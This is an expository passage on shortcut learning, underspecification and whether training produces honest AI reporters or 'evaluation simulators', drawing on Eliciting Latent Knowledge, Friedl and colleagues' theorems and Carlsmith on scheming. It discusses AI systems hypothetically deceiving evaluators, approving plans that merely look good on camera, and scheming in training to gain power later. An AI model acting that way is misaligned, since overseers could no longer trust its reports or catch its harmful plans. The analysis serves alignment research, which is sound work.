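A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The formula therefore predicts that the network will rely more on the weaker cue once that cue's factor is more than 1.24 times that of the stronger one. A cue that is right only 60% of the time would need a factor about five times that of the 90% cue. Because the derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity, the formula predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its strength.

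Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had found a similar effect with their banded cues. They made the easy cue only 95% reliable and added 49 hard cues that were always right. For each of six network sizes, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. Every network relied entirely on the easy cue and reached about 95% accuracy on held-out examples, although networks trained without that cue reached 100%. Accuracy on the training examples was at least 98%, so the networks had mostly memorised the exceptions to the easy cue instead of learning a rule that had no exceptions. The theory of Marty and colleagues is consistent with this result if 40,000 examples were too few to make the harder rule worthwhile.

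The two experiments concern different ways a rule can be easy to learn. A rule based on bands takes longer to describe than one based on a threshold. But amplifying a cue doesn't shorten the rule that uses it, so description length alone would not predict the bias that Hermann and colleagues found. For example, in their experiments with pictures, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave evidence about the label. A standard image network favoured the colour of the larger shape, even when the colour of the smaller one was more reliable.

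The same thing may explain why image networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more space than the objects in front of them. Hermann and colleagues trained a network to classify birds in pictures where the type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much more than an ideal classifier's would. Accuracy on those pictures improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour.

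### Shared words in language models

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. MNLI, a popular dataset of such pairs, contains few examples in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. A model can therefore do well on MNLI partly by checking for shared words.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) created a test set called HANS to catch models that rely on shared words to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Every word of each hypothesis appears in its premise, whether or not the hypothesis follows. For instance, the premise "The editor was thanked by the author" contains every word of the hypothesis "The editor thanked the author" but doesn't imply it.

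HANS covers three versions of the shortcut. In the broadest, a model accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise, in any order. In a narrower one, it accepts only unbroken stretches of the premise, such as "the lawyers slept" from "The judge near the lawyers slept". In the narrowest, it accepts only complete grammatical units of the premise, such as "the train left" from "If the train left, the guard waved".

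*SesameBERT* (2019), which presents a modified version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, reports that the original did well on MNLI but poorly on HANS. This suggests that BERT had learned to rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. Naik and colleagues had earlier added "and true is true" to hypotheses from MNLI, which reduces their overlap with the premise but leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model that relies on overlap should accept too many of the hypotheses in HANS and too few of the altered ones.

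Pretraining on a large amount of text did not prevent BERT from learning the shortcut when it was later trained on inference. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which BERT had to choose the right line of argument. Detecting words such as "not" was enough to beat chance, and BERT's performance fell to chance once researchers removed such cues from the dataset. But BERT is tiny compared with current models, and these results are weak evidence of how often those models take the same shortcuts.

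### A capable agent with the wrong target

When a shortcut fails, an image classifier gives a wrong label, while an agent may carry out a long series of skilful actions that lead to the wrong place. For example, the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues kept running to the end of the level after the researchers moved the coin.

The experiment separates an agent's skill from the target it pursues. Only the coin earned a reward, so an agent that missed the coin and one that fell into the first pit would both score zero. The researchers could tell them apart only by the agent's route, which showed where it was heading.

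*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, replicated the result and tested how much variety in training would fix it. Placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere in the level. The training levels did not have to cover every coin position, as long as running to the end no longer always meant reaching the coin. MNLI also contains a few examples that contradict its shortcut, but these were apparently too rare to stop BERT from learning it. The number of exceptions a network needs probably depends on how hard the intended rule is to learn.

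CoinRun is clearer evidence of underspecification than of simplicity bias. Always running right is plausibly simpler than finding a coin, but neither team measured the complexity of the two rules.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

In all these experiments, researchers infer a network's rule from its mistakes. With language models, they can also ask for a rule in words and compare it with the model's answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, and their designers meant them to be easy for people.

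The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each model had to give the new grid and the rule. Members of the team then judged whether the rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit them at all. The researchers also compared the models with people who had solved the same puzzles in an earlier study.

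| Solver | Puzzles solved | Share of correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models received the grids as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and they could run Python code. Many of their unintended rules used the numbers themselves. In one puzzle, the task was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the correct answer. In another puzzle, the task was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, then by colour number, and removed the first two. It fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

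These rules take longer to state in English than the intended ones, but they may still be easier for a model that receives a grid as numbers, since sorting numbers does not require recognising objects. This would fit the view that simplicity depends on what a system can already compute. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the models' parameters stayed fixed throughout. Each model had to infer a rule from a few examples in its instructions, so a model can pick up an unintended rule without further training.

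The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. People saw coloured pictures, not numbers, and might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had seen numbers. The researchers also could not classify people's rules for about 19% of their correct answers, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would have been about 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be considerably smaller than 20 percentage points.

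A model's stated rule might also differ from the process that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the answers followed from the rules in more than 90% of the cases they examined, though a model could still have found the answer in some other way. The classifications also varied between attempts: when each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of the cases that could be compared, although the overall proportions were stable.

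Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, o3 solved 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. Both models often understood the rule but failed to produce the right grid. All three models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues did not test their successors, so the exact percentages may no longer apply to the best models.

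### From surface cues to an evaluator's judgement

Colour, texture, shared words and the right-hand end of a level are surface cues that a network can detect fairly directly in its input. An engineer's opinion of a piece of code isn't in the code itself, so to predict it, a model has to work out what she would notice. On easy code, this includes most of the actual faults. Predicting her opinion could therefore take as much computation as detecting faults, or more. That networks tend to learn colour rather than orientation doesn't show that they would learn to predict an engineer's opinion rather than the truth.

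The engineer's judgement predicts her own labels at least as well as the truth does, so predictivity favours either the evaluation simulator or neither solution. None of these experiments measured which solution is more available.

If her judgement is easier to extract than the truth, both properties favour the evaluation simulator. But if faults are easier to detect than her opinion is to predict, the results of Hermann and colleagues give some reason for optimism. A network can favour an available cue over a more predictive one, so it might learn to detect faults even though this would contradict some of her labels. Crude approximations to her judgement, such as passing any code with tidy comments, may be easier to learn than either solution, and the experiments on surface cues apply most directly to those.

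Most of these studies also used artificial or partly artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that features have no general and rigorous definition. Researchers therefore use datasets whose features are relatively easy to identify, such as coloured digits or digits joined to photographs. Nobody can yet divide a code snippet into a part that shows whether it is faulty and a part that shows what an engineer would think of it, and then randomise one of them.

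Most of the image networks and game-playing agents also started from random parameters and learned a single task. Pretraining could change which cues are available. A language model trained on many code reviews may already have learned a lot about what reviewers tend to miss, but it will also have learned a lot about faults.

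## Why training feedback does not separate correct answers from answers that look correct

The experiments on shortcuts separated two cues by changing one and leaving the other alone. Training cannot separate the truth from the evaluator's opinion this way if she supplies all the labels, because the labels match her opinion even when she is wrong.

### Equal outputs give equal loss

The training loss is an average over the training examples:

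L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch between the output and the label. The parameters θ affect this average only through the outputs. If two settings θ₁ and θ₂ give the same output for each of the N inputs, every term in the sum is the same, and so is the loss. This holds for any penalty and any labels. The argument carries over to reinforcement learning, since two agents that behave identically in every training situation collect the same rewards.

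A held-out test applies the same formula to other examples. Suppose an honest code checker and an evaluation simulator disagree on one in 100,000 of the snippets that developers collect. A test on 10,000 random snippets then has about a 90% chance of containing no snippet on which they disagree. The engineer labels the test snippets too, so if the test does contain one, her label agrees with the simulator and the honest checker's answer is counted as an error, even if it is right.

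### Fifty networks with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a pipeline, the whole procedure for training and checking a model, underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Doing well on that data therefore cannot rule out underspecification.

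One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the average duration D of an infection. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows in proportion to e^((β − 1/D)t), so the early data determine only the difference β − 1/D. Both β = 0.5 with D = 5 days and β = 0.4 with D = 10 days give a difference of 0.3, and so the same early curve. But at the peak, about 23% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 40% in the second, and somebody who fits the model to the first few weeks of data cannot tell which to expect.

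The team found something similar in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On held-out photographs they performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The team reported related problems in models that detect eye disease, when tested on a type of camera missing from training, and in models that classify skin conditions, when tested across different skin types. Versions of BERT also differed in how much they relied on gender as a shortcut.

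These are old models, but the argument about equal loss doesn't depend on a network's size. The image experiment shows that chance can determine how a network behaves in new conditions without affecting its test score. But the effect of chance was limited, since all 50 copies did badly on the pixelated pictures and the differences between them were small compared with the drop they shared. The experiment provides little evidence about simulating an evaluator, because it used the same labels as the standard of correctness throughout.

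### Honesty in terms of probabilities

Friedl and colleagues include the evaluator in their analysis, which uses causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show facts, decisions and rewards as points, with an arrow from each point to whatever it directly influences. In one example, a model reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the model may be able to infer whether the sun was shining. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Sunshine is a latent variable, one that the people asking the questions cannot observe.

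Let Y be the fact in question, o what the model observes, and E the evaluator's verdict. The earlier definitions then take this form:

| Kind of answer | Which value the model reports |
|---|---|
| Truthful | the actual value of Y |
| Honest | the value y with the highest P(Y = y given o), according to the model's own picture of the world |
| Evaluation simulator | the value y with the highest P(E = y given o) |

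An honest answer can be untruthful for two reasons. A football referee whose linesmen are 99% accurate will sometimes repeat their mistakes because he lacks the information to do better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither obstacle exists. More precisely, if a model's observations determine the right answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct.

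This is encouraging because developers can reward honesty by rewarding true answers, at least on questions they can check. Even the referee with fallible linesmen does best by reporting what he thinks most likely, if an infallible video review checks every call afterwards and he earns a bonus for each correct one.

Statisticians have long used payment schemes of this kind, called proper scoring rules, to get honest probabilities from forecasters. But the forecasters can't be paid until the true outcome is known, and the developers of a code checker want honest answers to questions whose true answers they may never learn. Rewarding the model on questions with known answers can help only if its honesty carries over to the questions without them.

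### Perfect labels allow both solutions

Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues concerns an intended and an unintended goal that training fails to distinguish, because exactly the same behaviour is optimal for both in all the training conditions. The lemma also assumes that in some new conditions, any behaviour that is optimal for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. A model is "robustly capable" if its behaviour is optimal under every set of conditions in some range. If the training method may return any model that is robustly capable in training, it may return one that pursues the unintended goal in the new conditions.

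The proof considers a model that is optimal for the unintended goal everywhere. In training, any behavior that is optimal for that goal is also optimal for the intended one, so the model counts as robustly capable and the method may return it. In the new conditions, the model keeps its skill and its unintended goal, so it does very badly on the intended one.

Theorem 5.2 applies Lemma 1 to an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable models, it may return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof needs only two goals. One gives a reward of 1 for the most probable true answer, the other gives 1 for matching the evaluator's verdict, and both give 0 otherwise. As long as she is right, the two goals give every answer the same reward. On a question she gets wrong, the first goal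 rewards only the true answer and the second rewards only hers. The lemma then gives the result.

The theorem shows only that training *may* produce a simulator. It gives no probability, and it would still hold if only one training run in a billion produced one.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

Theorem 5.1 is much stronger because it applies when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. In that case, every robustly capable model is dishonest, and Friedl and colleagues conclude that such a model is an evaluation simulator.

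A mistake is learnable, in this sense, if the answer most likely to be true, given what the model observes, differs from the verdict the evaluator is most likely to give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a code snippet has a 95% chance of containing a fault. If the engineer evaluating it gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, she will still mark it as faulty with a probability of 86%. These random mistakes are not learnable, because the most likely verdict still matches the most likely truth. If she instead notices this particular kind of fault only 20% of the time, and never marks sound code as faulty, the probability that she marks the snippet as faulty falls to 19%. A model that can recognise the pattern then earns a reward 81% of the time by calling the code correct, and 19% of the time by reporting the fault.

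The proof starts from the reward, which is 1 if the model's answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. The optimal answer is therefore always the most likely verdict. A robustly capable model gives that answer even when a different answer is more likely to be true. In such cases its answer is dishonest, because the earlier result about capable models shows that its picture of the world is accurate enough to make the true answer the more probable one.

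This conclusion depends heavily on the model being optimal. A real network may never learn a rare pattern in the engineer's mistakes, and would then answer honestly where the theorem predicts that it won't. The training rewards also constrain the model only on the questions that training covers. A model that copied the engineer's mistakes in training and answered honestly everywhere else would get the same reward as one that copied them everywhere. Ruling out the first model requires assuming that the trained model would also be optimal by the evaluator's standard in new conditions. Its mixed behavior may well be harder for a network to learn than a consistent rule, but that depends on the network's inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

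### How few mistakes it takes

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how labelling mistakes interact with a preference for one of the solutions. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that the honest rule takes 10 fewer bits to specify than the simulator, and that every extra bit halves a rule's initial probability. The odds then start at 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the honest rule. Suppose also that each rule gives a probability of 0.99 to the label it predicts and 0.01 to the other label. Each new label changes the odds as follows:

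new odds = old odds × P(label given the honest rule) / P(label given the simulator).

A correct label that both rules predict multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.99, which is 1, so even a million such labels leave the odds at 1,024 to 1. A random slip that neither rule predicts multiplies them by 0.01/0.01, which is also 1. But when the engineer makes a learnable mistake, the simulator predicts her label and the honest rule doesn't, so the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the simulator.

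| Learnable mistakes in the training data | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for the honest rule |
| 1 | about 10 to 1 for the honest rule |
| 2 | about 9.6 to 1 for the simulator |
| 3 | about 950 to 1 for the simulator |

Two mistakes shift the odds by a factor of 99², or 9,801, which is enough to reverse the initial advantage. Other labels don't change the odds if both rules predict them equally well, whether the dataset contains ten of them or ten million. A true label on a snippet that the engineer would have got wrong shifts the odds by a factor of 99 in the other direction, cancelling one mistake.

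The number of mistakes needed to reverse the odds depends on the assumptions. If each rule gave a probability of only 0.9 to its predicted label, each mistake would shift the odds by a factor of 9, and four mistakes would reverse them. With the original confidence and an advantage of 100 bits instead of 10, it would take 16 mistakes. Gradient descent also doesn't calculate odds, and a network has more than two rules to choose from. In the experiments of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, networks kept relying on an easy cue that was wrong 5% of the time and mostly memorised the exceptions. A network might likewise keep answering honestly in general and memorise a few of the engineer's mistakes.

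Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had described the same situation informally in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, where people can see the diamond only through a camera. The system includes a model that predicts what the camera will show, and developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. The reporter could become a "direct translator", which puts the prediction model's representation of events into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both have the same loss if the people labelling the data never make a mistake, but if they make any, training favours the human simulator.

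They nevertheless regard labelling mistakes as the lesser problem. If a method already favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would also tolerate some small number of mistakes. A method that needs only 10,000 examples, for instance, could cope with an error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest several ways to reduce the damage:

- Developers could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative. Arbitrary differences between people's answers would then no longer favour the simulator.
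- They could train another AI system to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong, and leave out the questions on which people become unsure.
- They could look for the few training examples that push the reporter most strongly towards the simulator's answers, and then discard them or check them more carefully.

These suggestions are reasonable, but they probably work better for some mistakes than others. Extra care reduces slips, which do little harm if they are random. A blind spot can remain however careful the evaluator is, because she feels confident about the cases she gets wrong. The AI critic addresses this directly, but the developers would have to trust it to raise the right doubts. To look for influential examples, the developers also need some questions on which they know the two reporters disagree.

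Better-informed evaluators would also help, up to a point. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool onlookers, and then label what really happened. These labels penalize a reporter that predicts what the onlookers would think, but not one that predicts what a person would conclude after checking for every trick people can think of. That second reporter would still fail if the AI system found a trick beyond human understanding. A more knowledgeable evaluator therefore makes the simulator more accurate but does not necessarily remove it.

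### What the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 relies on a training method that is indifferent between an honest model and a simulator. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may return either. A method that trains until the model reaches a certain level of capability is not indifferent between capable and incapable models. But it can still be indifferent between an honest model and a simulator, because both can reach that level.

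With this definition, the theorem comes close to restating its premise. If the developers can't rule out that training will return a simulator, then it may return one. The theorem's main contribution is to show that perfect feedback in training does not remove this possibility, and to state the conditions exactly. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because the network's architecture can strongly favour one solution even when the method uses only feedback on behaviour.

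The same reasoning applies to absurd rules. Christiano, Cotra and Xu mention a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Before 2022, this rule would have fitted the training data as well as the honest one, so an indifferent method might have returned it. Realistic training methods are very unlikely to find such a rule, so it is not a practical concern. The evaluation simulator deserves more attention because it is a coherent rule that a network might plausibly learn, but a proof based on indifference cannot establish that a network might plausibly learn it.

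The theorem also assumes that feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, which does not include the model's beliefs. If they could read those beliefs reliably, they could reward honesty directly, so the theorem does not rule out methods that base feedback on the model's internal states.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes ontology mismatch, in which a model represents the world using different concepts from those people use to ask about it. In the vault example, a person might think of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the model represents what occupies each point in space. A translation between the two is fairly easy to describe. But if nothing in the model's representation corresponds to a variable in the question, the definition of honesty doesn't determine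 which answer is honest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this, and it limits how far their framework applies to systems with very unfamiliar concepts. Even when the model and the developers use the same concepts, though, training fails to single out the honest model.

Some of the other assumptions are generous to the evaluator, who reasons perfectly from what she sees and makes mistakes only because she sees too little. Real evaluators also reason badly, and at least some of the mistakes this adds are probably learnable. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the model's answers affect only its reward. This doesn't hold for an adviser whose answers people act on, but the lemma and Theorem 5.2 don't need the assumption.

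Of these assumptions, indifference is the one real training most clearly violates. Standard networks reach some functions vastly more often than others that fit the data equally well, as the counts of parameter settings showed. With perfect labels, whether training produces the honest model or the simulator therefore depends on inductive bias and, to some extent, on chance. A strong bias towards the honest model could still produce it when the labels contain a few learnable mistakes, and a bias towards the simulator could produce the simulator even when the labels contain none.

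## Is it simpler to answer honestly or to predict the evaluator?

If the labels are perfect, what the network learns depends largely on whether an honest reporter or an evaluation simulator is easier to learn. In 2021, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center contributed to two attempts to compare them by counting the bits each one needs. The two counts rest on different assumptions about what the network already contains, so they can give different answers.

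### One question about a diamond

Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system can operate in ways too complicated for a person to follow. The system considers many sequences of actions. For each one, a network called the predictor uses the camera's recent footage and the proposed actions to predict what the camera would record next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system carries out the sequence that this second model scores highest.

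Suppose one sequence would let in a robber, who would put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then leave with the real one. The predicted footage shows a diamond on its pedestal throughout. To get this footage right, the predictor has to represent the screen somewhere in its calculations, since it would otherwise predict an empty pedestal. The reporter is a second output of the same network and can read those calculations.

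A person now asks whether the diamond is still in the room. The direct translator looks at how the predictor represents the place where the diamond should be, finds that the diamond is gone, and answers "no". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the earlier footage, the proposed actions and the predicted footage. The person would see a diamond and wouldn't understand the actions, so the simulator answers "yes".

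During training, a much weaker AI system operates the vault. Any theft or tampering is obvious to the people watching, so both reporters answer all the training questions correctly. The developers hope to use the reporter later to reject plans that only look good on camera. If they have trained a human simulator, it will approve those plans, and the system will still have a reason to choose them.

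### Nine thousand bits

The simplest case for expecting the human simulator is an argument that Christiano set out earlier in 2021. It has five premises:

1. A capable model contains a detailed model of the world, and both solutions use it.
2. This world model includes people, so it can already predict what the evaluator will enter as a label.
3. To predict the evaluator, the network therefore needs only a short instruction that picks out this part of the world model.
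4. To answer honestly, the network needs rules for translating between its own concepts and ordinary language. The meanings of words involve a lot of arbitrary detail, so these rules are long.
5. Training tends to find the solution that takes fewer bits to specify.

Christiano illustrated the argument with a world model of N bits, where N is a trillion.

| Solution | World model | Getting an answer out of it | Total |
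|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the evaluator | N | 1,000 bits | N + 1,000 |
| Answering honestly | N | 10,000 bits | N + 10,000 |

If every extra bit halves a solution's initial probability, the odds in favour of predicting the evaluator are

2^(−(N + 1,000)) / 2^(−(N + 10,000)) = 2^9,000 to 1.

This is a number with 2,710 digits. The size of the world model cancels out, so only the difference of 9,000 bits matters.

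Christiano made up these figures to have something concrete to calculate with. Nobody has measured any of them, and swapping the 1,000 and the 10,000 would reverse the odds. Nobody has shown that each bit halves a solution's probability in a network of this size, either.

The numbers can still give an idea of how much evidence would overcome such a disadvantage. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a true label on a snippet that the engineer would have got wrong shifted the odds by a factor of 99 towards the honest rule. At that rate, 1,358 such labels would make up for 9,000 bits. That is a small dataset by modern standards, but the developers can't get these labels from the engineer.

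The premise that the world model includes people is plausible for language models, which learn by predicting text that people wrote, but much less plausible for a network that has seen only chest X-rays. The premise about translation is the most doubtful, because it depends on how closely the model's concepts resemble those of the people asking the questions.

### A reporter that builds its own model of people

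Christiano and colleagues start from the opposite intuition. They assume that the human simulator has to specify a complete model of how people think, including all their concepts, how those concepts relate and how people draw conclusions. The direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's calculations. To answer a single kind of question, such as where the diamond is, a translator needs only a few concepts, while a simulator may still need the whole model.

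By this measure, honesty is simpler as long as the predictor is fairly small. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats both the predictor's and the person's picture of the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, so that knowing some variables makes it possible to calculate probabilities for the others. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the size of the human net. But the direct translator has to connect that net to the predictor's, and the connections can become longer and more complicated as the predictor's net grows. The report gives no upper limit on their complexity, so translation could eventually become more complex than simulation.

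An appendix works through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to three short rules. The predictor represents every cell. The people in the example can only see how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They think in terms of objects, such as one that always has five live cells and moves diagonally.

To answer a question about an object, the direct translator needs a description of the exact arrangement of cells that makes up each kind of object. The human simulator only needs a description of how people expect the objects to behave. At one bit per cell, the translator needs 500 bits to describe five kinds of object with 100 cells each, and 500,000 bits if each kind has 100,000 cells. The rules of behaviour also get longer as the objects grow, but more slowly, so for large enough objects the translator needs a longer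 description than the simulator.

This example makes the claim more precise, but it depends on the patterns having no description much shorter than a list of their cells. A large object made of repeated parts would take less space to store. The example also shows that the problem can arise even with a simple predictor, since three rules govern the whole grid. Translation is complex only because people's concepts are so far removed from single cells.

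The evaluators' understanding could also grow along with the predictor. A commenter on the report pointed out that developers would probably give the evaluators AI assistants, as the report proposes. More computing power for the predictor would then mean more for the assistants, which would help the evaluators understand more. A model that simulates the evaluators would have to become more complex too, so it is not obvious that translation would ever become more complex than simulation.

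One of the report's authors agreed that this effect exists but gave two reasons to rely on it less when comparing complexity than when comparing computing time. There may be a fixed limit to how complex the best human understanding can become, even with help. The assistants might also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case they would add little that it doesn't already contain. Neither side offered a calculation, and the author did not claim strong views. The objection removes the apparent guarantee that simulating the evaluator eventually becomes easier than answering honestly, though it doesn't show that honesty stays easier.

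### Can the reporter reuse what the predictor knows about people?

The two counts differ mainly in how much complexity they assign to predicting the evaluator. In the example with 9,000 bits, the network already has a model of people and only has to point to it. In the report's main count, the reporter has to specify such a model itself.

| | The reporter reuses a model of people | The reporter builds its own |
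|---|---|---|
| Predicting the evaluator | a short pointer | a complete model of human thought |
| Answering honestly | translation rules | translation rules |
| Cheaper solution | predicting the evaluator, unless the translation rules are also very short | answering honestly, unless the translation rules are very long |

Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people if the two train together. They still concentrate on the case without reuse, because preventing reuse would not solve the problem. A reporter without access to that model could build its own, and this might still be simpler than translating. The case without reuse is also more general, since it applies to predictors that know nothing about people.

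For language models, the count that allows for reuse seems more realistic. Pretraining teaches a model a lot about what people say and believe, and developers then adjust the same parameters to make it answer questions. But the same information could make honest answers simpler to learn. A model that predicts people well has to represent, in some form, what they mean by words such as "diamond". If it could apply those meanings to its own picture of the vault, it wouldn't need to learn 10,000 bits of translation rules from scratch.

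Christiano recognised that the honest solution in his example specifies language twice, once in the model of people and once in the translation rules. He was unsure whether a network could avoid the repetition without becoming a simulator again. A model of people may represent the word "diamond" by whatever leads people to use it, including a convincing picture of a diamond. A reporter that relied on this representation would still answer "yes" when the robber put up the screen.

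### How different the concepts might be

How complex the translation rules are depends on the ontology mismatch between the model and the people who ask the questions. Christiano and colleagues describe several possibilities. A model might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, which they find a useful picture but don't consider very likely. A model might also work at a higher level than people do, for example by predicting social trends from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's calculations are useful but don't correspond neatly to any human concept.

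Translation can be difficult even when the model understands a subject much better than people do. In one of the report's examples, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI system represents viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and somebody asks whether there was miasma. Intuitively, the answer should be yes if a virus made them ill, because the word stands for whatever causes outbreaks of this kind. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be no, even if people would again blame miasma. The direct translator therefore needs a rule for what counts as miasma that is more reliable than people's judgement. The report treats this as a borderline case and doesn't require an honest reporter to get it right, but many everyday concepts are vague to some degree.

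The size of the mismatch in advanced AI systems is an empirical question. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, or might do part of their computation in ways that have no short explanation. They considered optimistic accounts plausible but didn't want to depend on them. They reject a training strategy if they can find one plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Finding a case where translation is difficult therefore gives them a reason to look for a better strategy, but they aren't predicting that ordinary training will produce a human simulator.

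### The case for honest answers

Christiano wrote in 2021 that many of the more optimistic machine learning researchers he had spoken to expected capable models to generalise by honestly reporting their beliefs. The report also grants that this is plausible at first sight. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the most natural way to answer a question about it may be to put that result into words.

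There is also an argument from the irregularity of human mistakes. Suppose the shortest description of an engineer's verdicts is "the truth, except in the following cases". Then

bits for the simulator = bits for the honest rule + bits for the exceptions,

and the simulator is always longer. The exceptions could take many bits, because what she misses depends on which languages she knows, which bugs she has met before and how tired she is. If all the training labels are correct, none of these exceptions ever occur in training. A network that stored them would use up bits without reducing its loss at all. By the two-part code of Marty and colleagues, it should learn the honest rule.

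This argument is strong when mistakes come from individual lapses and quirks, but much weaker when they come from missing information. The human simulator in the vault doesn't need a list of exceptions. It is wrong about the screen simply because it draws sensible conclusions from the footage and ignores everything else. A code checker could make the same kind of mistake by applying only the usual rules of good code review. It wouldn't match the engineer's verdict on every snippet, but it would pass most of the faults that good reviewers overlook.

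The best reason for optimism may be that a language model's concepts are similar to ours. It learns from text in which people describe the world in their own terms, so training strongly favors representing those terms. If the model has a usable concept of a faulty program, answering honestly requires little or no translation. It therefore matters whether language models have internal representations of truth, and researchers have tried to find them. Christiano himself was not confident that honest answers would take more bits, and thought there might be a simple way to specify the translation.

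### What it costs to point to a concept

A related debate concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. One argument for expecting it is that many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training can pick a very simple one, whereas a well-behaved model needs a specific and perhaps complicated goal. *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (Carlsmith, 2023) estimates how many bits the simpler goal could save. These estimates also bear on the choice between two concepts that a model already has, although the paper isn't about evaluation simulators.

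He first estimates how many parameters the concepts themselves require. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, then each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. But a schemer would also need to understand honesty, so it wouldn't save even that many. The comparison therefore depends on how many extra parameters a model needs to use a concept as a goal once it has the concept.

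Carlsmith pictures the concepts as entries in a numbered database and the goal as a pointer to one of them. If the database has 2^50 entries, or about 10^15, 50 bits are enough to number them all, so the average pointer needs at most 50 bits, however complex the concept it points to. Some pointers could be shorter, since entry 15 takes 4 bits and entry 125,355 takes 17. At one parameter per bit, a shorter pointer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. He regards this only as a rough guide, since real networks may have nothing like a database or a separate place for goals.

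If "what is true of this program" and "what the engineer would say about it" are both concepts in the code checker's world model, the same reasoning suggests that they differ in complexity by a few dozen bits at most, rather than 9,000, and that either could be the simpler one. This reasoning holds only if the model already has a concept that matches the question. If there is a large ontology mismatch, the honest reporter has no single concept to point to and needs the long translation rules.

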